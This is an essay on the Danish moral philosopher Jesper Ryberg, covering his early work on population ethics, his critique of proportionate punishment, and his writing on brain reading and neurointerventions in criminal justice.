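# Jesper Ryberg: his work on punishment, neuroethics and algorithmic sentencing

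## Education, career and collaborators

Jesper Ryberg is a Danish moral philosopher and Professor of Ethics and Philosophy of Law at Roskilde University. His main subject is the ethics of punishment. He became known in 2004 for a book arguing against the idea that punishments should be proportionate to crimes. He then turned to brain technologies that might keep offenders from committing new crimes, and more recently to the use of artificial intelligence in criminal courts. He and his Roskilde colleague Thomas Søbirk Petersen lead the Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI), which runs from September 2025 to August 2030.

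Ryberg began working on punishment fairly late. His first subject was population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how good their lives should be. He took it up in a small circle of young philosophers in Copenhagen.

### The Bioethics Research Group

In 1992 Ryberg founded the Bioethics Research Group with three other philosophers at the University of Copenhagen, Peter Sandøe, Nils Holtug and Klemens Kappel. Sandøe, who was in his thirties and had an Oxford doctorate, was the senior member. The other three were in their twenties. Ryberg started a PhD on population ethics in 1993 with Sandøe as his supervisor, and his *Topics on Population Ethics* came out in Copenhagen in 1996.

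*Bioethics Research Group and Beyond* (Holtug, Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues, 2020) is an insider account of the group, co-written by Ryberg and Sandøe, so its remarks on how far the group stood out from its surroundings call for a little caution. By this account, Danish philosophers of the time did little normative or applied ethics, and the academics who spoke up in public debates about biotechnology were mostly theologians. Copenhagen philosophers tended to work alone and to write for Danish readers. The new group met regularly, each time to criticise a draft presented by one of its members. From the start, its members aimed to publish in international journals and with publishers such as Oxford University Press. All the founders had spent part of their formative years at Oxford, and they kept up contacts with like-minded researchers in Britain, the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands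 and Australia.

They also shared an outlook, which Holtug and colleagues describe as consequentialist, welfarist, secular and argument-driven. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and welfarists add that the only thing that matters in an outcome is how well or badly lives go. The group's secularism set it apart from the theologians, and "argument-driven" refers to a style familiar from English-language analytic philosophy, in which a position is judged by the reasons for it. Members disagreed about how welfare should be distributed. Some were utilitarians, who count only the sum of welfare, some were egalitarians, and others were prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

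The group looked to reflective equilibrium, an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, for its method. One starts with general principles and firm judgments about particular cases, and where they conflict, one may revise either until they fit. Ryberg's early work concerned a conflict in which almost everyone trusted the judgment and rejected the principle, but he thought the judgment was the mistake.

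The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared ten billion people who all live very well with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If what matters is total welfare, the larger population is better as long as it is large enough. For example, if each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, the total is one trillion, so any population of more than a trillion people at a welfare of 1 is better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers have since thought that an acceptable theory must avoid it. Some hoped to do so by changing the account of what makes a life good, but Ryberg found it very doubtful that this would work. In *Is the Repugnant Conclusion Repugnant?*, Ryberg (1996) took the unpopular position of accepting the conclusion. In *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, Ryberg (2004) traced the feeling of repugnance to the false premise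 that a life barely worth living is far worse than an ordinary privileged one. He argued that much of a privileged person's daily life is neutral, and that the good moments don't greatly outweigh the bad. In his view, people believe otherwise because they remember selectively, evolution has attached them to staying alive, and they adjust their preferences to what they have. If he is right, the people in Parfit's larger population live roughly as comfortable people do now, and there is not much reason left to reject a theory for favouring that population.

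### Roskilde and the turn to punishment

The group dissolved in 1997, when Sandøe left for a chair at the Royal Veterinary and Agricultural University. Ryberg and Petersen took posts at Roskilde University. The university lists Ryberg's degrees as a PhD and a dr.phil., the Danish higher doctorate awarded for substantial research after the PhD. Since 2005 he has headed the university's Research Group for Criminal Justice Ethics, which studies ethical questions in policing, the courts and the punishment system.

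Punishment is a problem for philosophers because it consists of things that are ordinarily wrong. The state locks people up, takes their money or, in some countries, kills them. Someone who did any of this to a neighbour would be a criminal, so the state must justify doing it to people who have broken the law. Philosophers offer two main kinds of justification.

Retributivism is the family of theories that justify punishment on the grounds that offenders deserve it. If a man confesses to a serious assault he committed forty years ago and has been harmless ever since, sending him to prison may prevent no crime. A retributivist can still hold that he should go because of what he did.

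Consequentialists about punishment believe that only its good effects, such as less crime, can justify it. Suppose a year of supervision would keep a burglar from reoffending, and deter other burglars, just as well as a year in prison. A consequentialist would then consider the prison sentence wrong, because it adds suffering and achieves nothing extra.

The principle of proportionality holds that more serious crimes should be punished more severely, and equally serious crimes equally severely. An armed robber should get more than a shoplifter, and two shoplifters who did the same thing in the same circumstances should get the same. In *The ethics of proportionate punishment*, Ryberg (2004) denied that this principle follows in any simple way from retributivism. The orthodox view has been that it does, since those who have done worse deserve worse. Ryberg's argument is about what retributivists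 are entitled to infer from their own theory, so a reader can accept it without sharing the consequentialism of the Copenhagen years.

At Roskilde, Ryberg has also examined the common view that young offenders should get milder punishments than adults because they are less responsible, and he has written on the difficulties that war criminals raise for penal theory. Another of his subjects, which theorists of desert seldom discuss, is that punishment costs money that a state could spend on its other legitimate obligations.

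In 2011 Ryberg received the Elite Research Prize, a Danish state award for researchers under 45. The Carlsberg Foundation (2025) lists him and the neurobiologist Gitte Moos Knudsen as the two winners of its 2014 research prize. A monograph fellowship of 920,000 Danish kroner supported the Carlsberg Foundation's *Punishment and Brain Interventions* project, in which Ryberg set out to determine when, if ever, the state should use neurointerventions (drugs or devices that act directly on the brain) to lower an offender's risk of reoffending. He published a book on the subject in 2020.

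### Three collaborators

Petersen has worked with Ryberg the longest. He joined the Copenhagen group in 1997, the year it broke up, to write a PhD on the ethics of assisted reproduction. According to Roskilde University, he completed the doctorate in 2001, came to Roskilde as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005 and has been a full professor of ethics there since 2019. He has also sat on the Danish Council on Ethics. Within criminal justice he specialises in criminalisation, the question of which acts the state should make crimes, and he wrote *Why Criminalize?* (2019) on the subject. Ryberg studies how courts should sentence offenders for acts that are already crimes. They have written together on neuroethics and criminal justice, and they jointly manage CenCAI.

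Ryberg and Petersen have taken different positions on the repugnant conclusion. In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Petersen criticised the attempt to make the conclusion acceptable, focusing on the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends a position close to Ryberg's. One of Petersen's objections is that the defence relies on the controversial claim that privileged people today have lives only barely worth living. This objection also applies to Ryberg. The psychological biases he lists give some reason to think that people overrate their lives, but they do not show by how much, and the argument needs the error to be large. Petersen also objected that Tännsjö addresses the wrong comparison. This objection has some force even if ordinary lives are close to neutral, because Parfit compared his vast population with one in which everybody lives very well. Even if people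 in the vast population live much as people do today, that does not settle how that population compares with people who are much better off than anyone now alive.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen came to the Copenhagen group in 1994 from Aarhus, via a doctorate at Oxford. He is now a political scientist at Aarhus University and works mainly on equality and discrimination, including what discrimination is, what makes it wrong, and whether affirmative action is a defensible remedy. Holtug and colleagues count him among those involved in the Roskilde group, and he took part, with Petersen and Frej Klem Thomsen, in a research project that Ryberg managed from 2013 to 2016. He also co-edited the *Companion to Applied Philosophy*, which included Ryberg and Petersen's 2017 chapter on neuroethics. He has played a smaller part than Petersen in Ryberg's work on punishment, and his closest joint publication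 with Ryberg is the history of the group.

Julian V. Roberts, a sentencing scholar working in England, is a collaborator from outside the Copenhagen circle. He and Ryberg have edited at least five books together since 2014. Such a partner is valuable to a philosopher of punishment because arguments about how severely to punish rely on claims about what courts do, what the public wants or whether longer sentences reduce crime, and philosophers are not trained to check these claims. Holtug and colleagues note that Ryberg has often worked closely with criminologists and taken his lead from new empirical studies.

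### The edited volumes

Much of this collaboration has gone into edited books. For several of them, Ryberg chose an everyday court practice or a recurring theoretical problem on which no one had yet assembled a book, then brought together people who disagreed about it.

Ryberg worked on population ethics before punishment became his main field, and he kept returning to it long afterwards. He and Tännsjö edited *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2004), the first volume devoted entirely to Parfit's problem. Both editors were willing to accept the conclusion, but the book includes several attempts to avoid it. Ryberg also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) with Tännsjö and Gustaf Arrhenius. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), he described the search for a theory that avoids the conclusion as the field's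 central task.

The first neglected question in penal theory was how to punish repeat offenders. Most Western countries punish a person with earlier convictions more severely than a first-time offender for the same crime. This "recidivist premium" is modest in some places and very large under American-style "strike laws". It is far from obvious why earlier crimes should count again if the offender has already served a sentence for them, and for a long time few theorists tried to explain it. The first two international collections on the question were *Previous Convictions at Sentencing* (2010), which Roberts edited with Andreas von Hirsch and to which Ryberg contributed, and *Recidivist Punishment* (2012), which Ryberg edited with Claudio Tamburrini.

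Ryberg next turned to public opinion. Politicians often defend harsher sentences by saying that voters want them, an argument he has criticised in several works. *Popular Punishment* (Ryberg and Roberts, 2014) collects papers on whether the public's views should affect how severely courts punish. The Dutch scholar Jan de Keijser joined Ryberg and Roberts for *Sentencing Multiple Crimes* (2018), on offenders who are sentenced for several crimes at once, and *Predictive Sentencing* (2019), on whether courts should sentence people according to the danger they pose. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists Ryberg and Roberts's *Sentencing the Self-Convicted*, on guilty pleas and the lighter sentences that usually come with them. Their 2022 book on artificial intelligence in sentencing followed the same plan.

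Holtug and colleagues call most of these collections the first of their kind, a judgment that is partly Ryberg's own. The claim is modest, because a book can be the first on a question without answering it. In *How to punish a criminal who has committed multiple crimes?*, a Roskilde University news article on the 2018 volume, Ryberg acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about what such offenders deserve, but said the work had brought them nearer to some well-considered answers.

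A few of the books Ryberg edited are more general. Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, lists *New Waves in Applied Ethics* (2007), edited with Petersen and Clark Wolf, and *Punishment and Ethics* (2010), edited with J. Angelo Corlett. Ryberg wrote two chapters of the latter, one on measuring the severity of punishments and one on public opinion. He also edited *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Punishment* (2025), a reference work on the whole field, including the long-running dispute between retributivists and consequentialists that the more specialised collections mostly address indirectly.

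## His criticism of proportionate punishment

Ryberg's *The Ethics of Proportionate Punishment* (2004) examines how severely the state may punish, a question philosophers have written about much less than whether it may punish at all. Retributivists answer that punishment should be proportionate to the crime. Ryberg raises four objections. He denies that this principle follows from retributivism, and he argues that people who accept it anyway have no adequate way to rank crimes by gravity, to rank punishments by severity, or to connect the two rankings. The objections are independent, so a retributivist who wants to derive actual sentences from the principle has to answer all four.

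The principle still has wide support. In *Retributive Justice*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry last revised in November 2026, Walen (2014) counts retributivist views among the dominant candidates for justifying punishment and includes proportionality in his definition of them. He also lists proportionality among the features that philosophers still contest.

### The case for proportionality

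Andreas von Hirsch, a leading defender of proportionate punishment, bases his argument on blame. A fine and a tax may cost a person the same amount, but the fine also condemns what the person did. In *Censure and Sanctions* (1993), von Hirsch argued that the state should respond to crime with a deprivation that expresses censure. He concluded that the state should scale punishments to how blameworthy the conduct is, because "the severity of the sanction expresses the stringency of the blame". On this view, a court that gave a rapist six months and a shoplifter a year would be declaring the shoplifting worse.

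Proportionality also protects offenders. Suppose a court could deter a hundred shoplifters by jailing one for ten years. Most people would object, and Walen notes that consequentialists have trouble explaining this discomfort. A proportionalist can explain it by saying that no shoplifter deserves ten years.

### From desert to proportionality

In *Retributivism and the (Lack of) Justification of Proportionality*, Ryberg (2021) developed the book's first objection by asking what an offender deserves. Some retributivists say suffering, while von Hirsch and other "expressionists" say censure. Ryberg calls whatever the offender deserves the "desert object", and on these theories punishment is the means of delivering it. He argues that proportionality follows only if two conditions hold. The Necessity Requirement is that offenders can get the desert object only through a punishment whose severity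 matches the amount they deserve. The Sufficiency Requirement is that punishment always delivers the desert object.

If the desert object is suffering, the Necessity Requirement fails. If two men commit the same assault and one of them then goes through a long and painful illness, he has already had some of the suffering he deserves. The state should therefore punish him less than the other man, although their crimes were equal.

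The appeal to censure faces a similar problem, because people usually blame each other in words. Expressionists therefore have to explain why the state should use prison. Von Hirsch answers that hard treatment gives offenders an extra, self-interested reason not to offend again. Ryberg replies with an example of two offenders who have committed equally serious crimes. Three months in prison would remove all of the first offender's incentive to reoffend, while the second would need a year. Nine more months would add nothing to the first offender's incentives, and von Hirsch accepts that censure can take other forms. The court should therefore release the first offender after three months and convey the rest of the blame verbally or symbolically. Both offenders would then receive equal censure but unequal punishment. The example assumes that blame in one form adds to blame in another. Ryberg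 defends this assumption by comparing blame with praise, since a person who receives money and a medal gets more praise than one who receives only the money.

Antony Duff, another leading expressionist, sees punishment as a penance that should lead the offender to repent and reform. But people repent at different speeds. If one offender has fully reformed after six months and another needs eight, Ryberg sees no reason to hold the first for two more months. Others have suggested that offenders will not believe the condemnation is serious unless hardship comes with it. Ryberg imagines two people who declare their love, one more strongly than the other, and then both propose marriage. The stronger declaration does not seem insincere just because both people made the same proposal. Likewise, the same amount of hardship may convince every offender that the condemnation is serious, however grave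 the crime.

The Sufficiency Requirement fails if some offenders never understand the message. If punishment is meant to convey a certain amount of blame, and two people serve a year for the same crime but only one feels condemned, there is a reason to punish the other again. An expressionist could avoid this result only by holding that punishment never fails to communicate, but no other form of communication is that reliable.

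Defenders of von Hirsch's view could reply that courts also address victims and the public, who might think sentences of three months and a year express different degrees of blame, whatever the judge said. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the answer might depend on what they were used to.

Ryberg considers the simpler answer that what offenders deserve is punishment itself. Walen's definition takes this form. Ryberg accepts that it satisfies both requirements, but expressionists can't adopt it without giving up their explanation of punishment as a way of conveying blame. A retributivist could instead keep the desert object and require only that it, not the punishment, be proportionate to the crime. Courts would then have to determine how much of what each offender deserves has already come about in other ways.

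Sentencing already takes account of some hardship that isn't meant as punishment. A person who spends six months in jail awaiting trial and then gets a one-year sentence usually serves only six months more, even though nobody meant the detention as punishment. The legal scholar Adam Kolber has used this practice to argue against retributivists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, a 2020 supplement to Walen's entry, calls his criticism the most difficult one based on proportionality. If hardship outside the punishment counts, it is hard to say why illness or bereavement shouldn't.

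Ryberg argues in detail only against expressionism, and more briefly against the view that offenders deserve suffering, and he does not claim to have refuted every retributivist. But his argument also applies to "negative" retributivists, who use desert only to set a maximum punishment, because they too want higher maximums for graver crimes.

### Ranking crimes and punishments

Even if retributivism supports proportionality, someone still has to say which crimes are worse. Most theorists measure a crime's gravity by the harm it does or risks and by how much the offender is to blame for it. A crime can rank high on one measure and low on the other. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for example, asked whether it is worse to destroy a city through negligence or to wound one policeman on purpose. To answer, one needs to know how much extra harm makes up for a given reduction in blame, and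 there is no agreed way to work this out. Theorists also disagree about whether a failed murder attempt is as grave as a successful one, and whether growing up in severe deprivation makes an offender less culpable. Ryberg discussed the problem of ranking crimes in the book and again in "Proportionality and the Seriousness of Crimes", a chapter in a collection edited by the American criminologist Michael Tonry. He thinks other theorists have mostly ignored it.

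Manwaring (2021) offers a practical reply. Almost everyone agrees that murder is worse than robbery and robbery worse than petty theft, and legislators have written sentencing codes without much trouble over the ranking. In experiments, Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban found that people from many backgrounds ranked crimes of violence, theft and deception with surprising consistency, even when two thefts differed mainly in whether the thief had walked into an open garage or broken into a locked house. This agreement makes Ryberg's objection less damaging for the central crimes, but it helps less with drug possession or breaches of licensing rules, and it can't show that the shared ranking is correct. People can also agree on an order without agreeing on how much worse one crime is than the next.

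Punishments are also hard to rank, because their severity depends on harshness as well as length. It is not obvious whether six months in a brutal prison is worse than a year in a decent one. The same prison can also affect people very differently, and a year in a small cell is much worse for someone with claustrophobia. Measuring severity by what prisoners experience would mean giving equally guilty offenders sentences of different lengths, while measuring it by the freedoms they lose would mean that equal sentences hurt some people far more than others. A judge could show mercy to an unusually sensitive offender, but mercy means giving people less than they deserve, so it presupposes a way to measure what they deserve.

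It is also unclear which hardships belong to the punishment. A prisoner may lose a job, a home and a marriage, though the judge ordered none of these losses. Ryberg's objection has support on this point from Husak, himself a retributivist, who accepts in *The Metric of Punishment Severity* that nobody can apply proportionality without a common measure of severity, and that there may be no single measure.

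### The anchoring problem

Even complete and correct rankings would not settle how severe punishments should be in absolute terms, which is known as the anchoring problem. One country might punish a theft, a burglary and a robbery, in ascending order of gravity, with 1, 2 and 3 months in prison, and another with 1, 2 and 3 years. Both countries punish the graver crimes more severely and can treat equal crimes equally. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either country's sentences, although the second country's are twelve times as long.

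Knowing that the robbery was exactly three times as grave as the theft would not settle the dispute, because both countries already give the robbery three times the sentence. If *g* is the gravity of a crime and *s* its sentence, both countries follow the formula *s* = *kg* but disagree about the value of *k*. If everyone accepted one sentence as correct, that would fix *k* and therefore every other sentence. If theorists knew only how large the gaps in gravity between crimes were, the formula would be *s* = *a* + *bg*, and they would need two fixed sentences. If they knew only the order of gravity, they could use any rule under which sentences rise with gravity, so fixing the theft at one month and the robbery at three years would still allow any sentence in between for the burglary.

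In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2023) illustrates the problem with more extreme cases. A state could imprison minor thieves for 25 years, as long as it punished every graver crime more severely. It could also fine murderers 100 dollars, as long as all other offenders paid less.

An eye for an eye, or *lex talionis*, would set absolute levels of punishment, but taking ten dollars from someone who stole ten dollars is too lenient, and torturing a torturer is monstrous. John Kleinig and Don Scheid proposed matching the gravest crime with the most severe punishment and the least grave with the mildest. The sentences then depend on which punishments are on the list. If the most severe is life in prison, a burglar whose crime falls in the middle of the scale may serve many years, but if it is five years, perhaps two. So the proposal still needs an independent reason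 for choosing the top of the scale, and finding one is much of the anchoring problem.

Many retributivists settle for rough limits. A 100-dollar fine is clearly too little for murder and 40 years is clearly too much for littering, so each country may choose its anchors within the acceptable range and use the ranking to set the other punishments. This is a reasonable reply to the extreme cases, but if both one month and one year are acceptable for a theft, desert gives no reason to prefer either country's punishment in the example. The choice must then rest on something else, such as convention, crime prevention or a preference for milder punishments. Greg Roebuck and David Wood conclude from the same vagueness that the state can never show that a punishment is not excessive, so it should stop punishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement endorses a more moderate response from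 the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström, that states should keep to the lower end of the acceptable range.

Ryberg's view has changed little in twenty years. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that a few retributivists have tried to set absolute levels of punishment, but finds only the outlines of very general frameworks in their work. As a result, there is also no clear standard for judging a computer program that recommends sentences.

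Anyone who solved the anchoring problem would still have to say what to do when equal treatment conflicts with the fitting punishment. Suppose a court has given one thief 20 years when two months of probation would have been right, and a second thief then commits an identical theft. If equal treatment always comes first, the second thief should also get 20 years. If the fitting punishment always comes first, the second thief should get probation, but the same rule would count a reform as progress if it brought the average sentence for theft one day closer to the right level, even if it made sentences for identical thefts vary much more widely. Ryberg rejects both rules. The alternative is to weigh the two values against each other, but he knows of no one who has explained how. Duus-Otterström (2019), in *Weighing Absolute and Relative Proportionality in Punishment*, also holds that both values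 count and can conflict, and regards the conflict as an important and long-neglected puzzle for retributivists.

### Repeat and multiple offenders

If a first burglary normally brings 12 months in prison, a burglar whom the police catch every time might get 12 months, then 15, then 18, for a total of 45. Another burglar commits three identical burglaries before the police catch him. Three first-offence sentences would total 36 months, but most courts apply a "bulk discount", and he might get 24. These figures are invented, but Tonry describes the pattern as typical of Western countries in an abstract in the American Judges Association's *The Multiple Offense Paradox* (2016). He also observes that retributive theories provide little guidance on either the increases or the discount. Holtug and colleagues, including Ryberg, credit Tonry with being the first to point out the apparent inconsistency.

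It affects many people. Petersen says about 80 per cent of convicted people have an earlier conviction. Roskilde University says up to 40 per cent of criminal cases in several countries involve more than one offence.

Retributivists disagree about the extra punishment for repeat offenders. Some reject it as a second punishment for the earlier crime. Others defend a "progressive loss of mitigation". For example, if the full sentence for a burglary is 18 months, a first offender gets six months off because anyone can give in to temptation once. The reduction falls to three months for a second burglary and to nothing for a third. A fourth burglary would also bring 18 months. By contrast, California's three-strikes legislation sends people to prison for 25 years to life after a third conviction, according to ScienceNordic's *Serial criminals could be punished less harshly*.

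Progressive loss of mitigation could explain part of the gap between the two burglars. The second had no convictions when he committed his three burglaries, so perhaps he should keep the first-offender reduction for all of them. That would reduce the total from 45 months to 36, but it doesn't justify a further reduction to 24.

A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blog describes two retributivist defences of the bulk discount. The first, "overall proportionality", is the view that no number of lesser crimes can be as wrong as a single crime of a much graver type. If no number of car thefts is morally equivalent to one rape, the total sentence for car thefts should never reach the sentence for a rape. The second defence appeals to mercy. Without a discount, a 25-year-old who has committed 100 burglaries would leave prison at 75, even if each burglary carried only six months.

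In *Retributivism and multiple offending* (2005), Ryberg argued that both kinds of defence are theoretically flawed and inadequate in practice. Suppose that each burglary brings a year in prison and that the ceiling for any number of them is six years. Someone who has committed three burglaries is well below the ceiling, so the ceiling can't by itself explain the discount that courts give him. From the seventh burglary on, each new one adds nothing to the sentence. Defenders of the ceiling add a principle of parsimony, that the state should punish no more than it needs to, but this seems to favour milder sentences for single crimes as well. Appeals to mercy give no special reason to favour multiple offenders either, because fifty years in prison ruins a life whether the sentence is for a hundred crimes or for one.

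Ryberg prefers a consequentialist answer. He told Roskilde University that there is no evidence that making offenders serve their sentences one after another, instead of at the same time, reduces crime. If it does not, the third year for the second burglar in the example adds suffering without preventing crime. This supports some discount, but setting its size would take much better evidence about the effects of particular sentences. A consequentialist also does not need to defend both existing practices, and may well conclude that courts punish repeat offenders too severely.

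Two contributors to the 2018 volume that Ryberg co-edited reached different conclusions about whether retributivists can do without this help. Bennett (2017), in *Retributivism and Totality*, argued that a proper understanding of judges' discretion shows the conflict between retributivism and bulk discounts to be only apparent. Hoskins (2018), in *Multiple-Offense Sentencing Discounts*, examined three retributivist strategies, including an absolute maximum and an analogy with blame and making amends in private life. He concluded that they either fail or become hybrid theories that no longer rely on desert alone.

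### Cost and public opinion

In "Retributivism and Resources" (2013), Ryberg raised a problem for "positive" retributivists, who believe that the state has a duty to give offenders the punishment they deserve. Punishment takes money that the state also needs for its other duties. If punishment always came first, the state might have to close a hospital to keep thieves in prison, but if it always came last, many guilty people would go free. Positive retributivists therefore need to say how much deserved punishment is worth compared with medical care or schooling, which they can't work out from desert alone.

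Ryberg rejects the proposal, the subject of *Popular Punishment*, that public opinion could solve the anchoring problem by settling what theory may not be able to, such as whether a burglary deserves two months or two years. The proposal can mean different things. If what people deserve depends on what the majority thinks, ten years would be the right sentence for shoplifting if a majority favoured it. If popular views are only evidence of what offenders deserve, it matters whether the people who hold them know much about crimes and sentences. On a consequentialist version, courts should avoid sentences that would destroy public trust. That may be a good reason to take opinion into account, but it depends on how much a given sentence would actually reduce trust, and it does not show that the popular sentence is deserved.

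### Over-punishment

Many penal theorists believe that courts punish too severely. The criminologists among them cite evidence on crime prevention, and Ryberg (2024) quotes Tonry's conclusion, from a review of research on deterrence and incapacitation, that "few convicted offenders should be sent to prison and for shorter times". Husak adds that many acts that are now crimes should not be, so any punishment for them is excessive. Among retributivists, Richard Singer would reserve prison for the most serious crimes, and von Hirsch thinks that even those should rarely carry more than five years in prison. Ryberg shares the view that punishment is too severe, and the history he wrote with Holtug and colleagues places him and Petersen among those who think that states often overuse prison and that penalties in many countries, especially the United States, are too high.

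Ryberg denies that retributivists can say how much punishment a crime deserves, but he can still agree with them about over-punishment, because as a consequentialist he doesn't need to know what a crime deserves. If five years in prison prevent no more crime than four, the fifth year is too much. For retributivists, over-punishment means punishing offenders more than they deserve, so they need at least a rough idea of what offenders deserve. A rough idea is probably enough to condemn 25 years for a minor theft, but it is of little use in deciding whether a robber who got four years should have got three.

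## Brain technologies in criminal justice

Courts and prisons could use neuroscience either to find out what is in someone's mind or to change it. Brain reading might show whether a suspect is lying or recognises the murder weapon. A neurointervention might make a convicted offender less likely to commit another crime. Ryberg has written about both, but mostly about neurointerventions. Holtug and colleagues, including Ryberg himself, describe his work on neurointerventions as his most significant contribution in this area.

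### Reading the brain

One way to read the brain is to measure the P300 response, an electrical signal in the brain that is correlated with recognition. Geukes (2024) gives the example of showing a suspect five weapons, including the murder weapon. A strong response to the murder weapon suggests that the suspect has seen it before.

Brain-based tests can be wrong, as can witnesses and juries. In *When Should Neuroimaging Be Applied in the Criminal Court?* (2014), Ryberg asked how good brain imaging must be before courts use it to help decide guilt. His answer, the "ideal comparative view", is that courts should ask whether using it would bring them closer to an ideal system of justice than doing without it.

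Courts need a theory of punishment to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. Suppose that in 1,000 trials without brain scans, courts would convict 10 innocent people and acquit 100 guilty ones, and that with scans they would convict 15 innocent people and acquit 60 guilty ones. The scans would prevent 40 wrongful acquittals and cause 5 wrongful convictions, so they would be an improvement only if a wrongful conviction is less than eight times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Ryberg argues that retributivism is poorly suited to helping courts make this judgment. In both kinds of error, someone fails to get what he deserves, and we cannot work out from desert alone how much worse one error is than the other. A retributivist could say that avoiding wrongful convictions always comes first, but a state that followed this rule strictly could never punish anyone.

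Even an accurate test might invade a suspect's privacy. In "Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy" (2017), Ryberg asked whether reading someone's brain against their will violates a moral right. People often work out what others are thinking from their faces and voices. A detective who sees a suspect flinch at a photograph of a knife may learn as much as a P300 test would reveal, and the suspect hasn't consented to that either. Ryberg argued that it is hard to define a violation of mental privacy in a way that doesn't also cover this everyday mind reading.

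People's inability to control their brain signals doesn't seem enough to distinguish brain reading from reading faces, because people can't stop themselves blushing either, and nobody thinks it wrong to notice a blush. A more promising reply is that the difference is one of degree, like the difference between glancing at a neighbour's lit window and pointing a telescope at it. Anyone who gives this reply would then have to say how much brain reading is too much.

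Forced brain reading may also be wrong for reasons that do not depend on a moral right to mental privacy. In *Neurolaw* (Ligthart, van Toor and colleagues, 2021), van Toor argues that detecting memories in sleeping suspects would infringe their right under European human rights law not to incriminate themselves.

Ryberg also co-wrote "Minding Rights" (2023), a paper on proposed "neurorights" such as mental privacy and mental integrity. Its roughly twenty authors included prominent defenders of such rights and sought a minimal shared understanding of the terms, so Ryberg's co-authorship does not mean that he gave up his earlier doubts.

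### An offer of early release

*Neurointerventions, Crime, and Punishment* (Ryberg, 2020) deals separately with treatment in return for a lighter sentence, compulsory treatment, and treatment as punishment. In the first case, a prison might offer to release a man after two years of a four-year sentence for serious assault if he takes a drug that lowers aggression. Ryberg had already discussed such offers in *Punishment, Pharmacological Treatment, and Early Release* (2012).

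Some evidence suggests that drugs can reduce offending. In *Neurointerventions and crime prevention* (2021), Ryberg cites a Swedish study of more than 25,000 patients with ADHD, who had far fewer convictions while taking medication. Patients may also take their medication more reliably when their lives are going well, which could explain part of the difference. Other studies found less anger and impulsivity in people taking SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. However, the one he cites on repeat violent offenders was an open trial, in which participants know what they are taking. In *Neurointerventions, Crime, and Punishment*, a review of Ryberg's book, Sarazin (2021) sees a growing ability to target brain impairments that predispose people to violence. Ryberg also discusses an implant that would detect an oncoming aggressive outburst and release a drug to stop it. No such implant exists,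 but he thinks ethicists should consider such technologies before engineers build them.

The offer arguably lets the man escape part of the punishment he deserves, while someone who committed the same assault and refused the drug would serve all four years. A retributivist could reply that the drug is itself part of the punishment. In her chapter *Retributivism and the Moral Enhancement of Criminals Through Brain Interventions*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw discusses Ryberg's argument that retributivists could accept brain interventions as punishment. But a court would then have to decide how many months in prison are equivalent to taking a drug with particular side effects, and Ryberg has argued that nobody has an adequate way to rank punishments by severity.

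### Four objections of principle

In his chapter for Ligthart and colleagues' volume, Ryberg describes a common exchange in this debate. A critic objects that treating offenders would violate something important, such as their autonomy. A defender replies by describing a treatment, or a way of giving it, that would not. If the objection is that treatment always violates autonomy, one such example refutes it, even if most actual treatments do violate autonomy.

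**Autonomy.** An autonomous person lives by his own values and decisions. A therapist has to persuade the man to control his temper, but the drug works whether or not he sees any reason to. The strongest form of the objection is that the state is replacing his motives with ones it prefers. Ryberg thinks it is hard to object to offering a pill that has few side effects and prevents a lot of crime, as long as the offender is fully informed and free to choose. This is a good answer if the man hates his outbursts, because the drug then helps him live by his own values. It is less convincing if he regards his temper as part of who he is and takes the drug only to get out. Ryberg's answer does not justify forcing the drug on him.

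**Freedom.** The British philosopher John Harris has defended the "freedom to fall", the idea that there is no virtue in doing right if one could not have done wrong. A drug that made violence impossible would take this freedom away. Ryberg's method requires only an example of a milder drug, which makes the man less easily provoked but leaves him able to hit someone. Ryberg also points out that an offender who stops committing crimes no longer risks going back to prison. The objection therefore fails in the example, because the man can still do wrong and gets out two years early. It has more force against the imagined implant, although Harris's defenders would still have to explain why the freedom to assault people is worth protecting despite the harm to victims.

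**Mental self-determination.** In "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued that the law protects people's bodies well but their minds only partly, and that it should recognise a human right to decide what happens in one's own mind. They were especially concerned with influences that bypass a person's control, such as a drug already acting on the brain, which a person can't consider and reject as they could an argument.

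One could reply that prison changes people's minds too, often for the worse. According to Bioethics Today's *Neurointerventions*, David Birks and Alena Buyx answer that compulsory neurointerventions are wrong, other things being equal, because they intentionally interfere with mental states that are not bad in themselves. A prisoner's depression is usually a side effect of his sentence, whereas the drug is meant to change his mind. But sentences meant to deter are also meant to change minds, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. Birks and Buyx also accept that other considerations can outweigh the wrong of a compulsory neurointervention.

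If the man agrees to the treatment, he can be said to exercise his right to mental self-determination. For treatments that always infringe this right, Ryberg argues instead that keeping someone in prison longer than is justified may violate a weightier right to freedom, in which case treatment could be the lesser evil. Infringing the right therefore need not make treatment wrong, but Bublitz and Merkel could insist that control of one's mind matters more than freedom of movement. Until someone explains how to compare the two, the objection to compulsory treatment stands.

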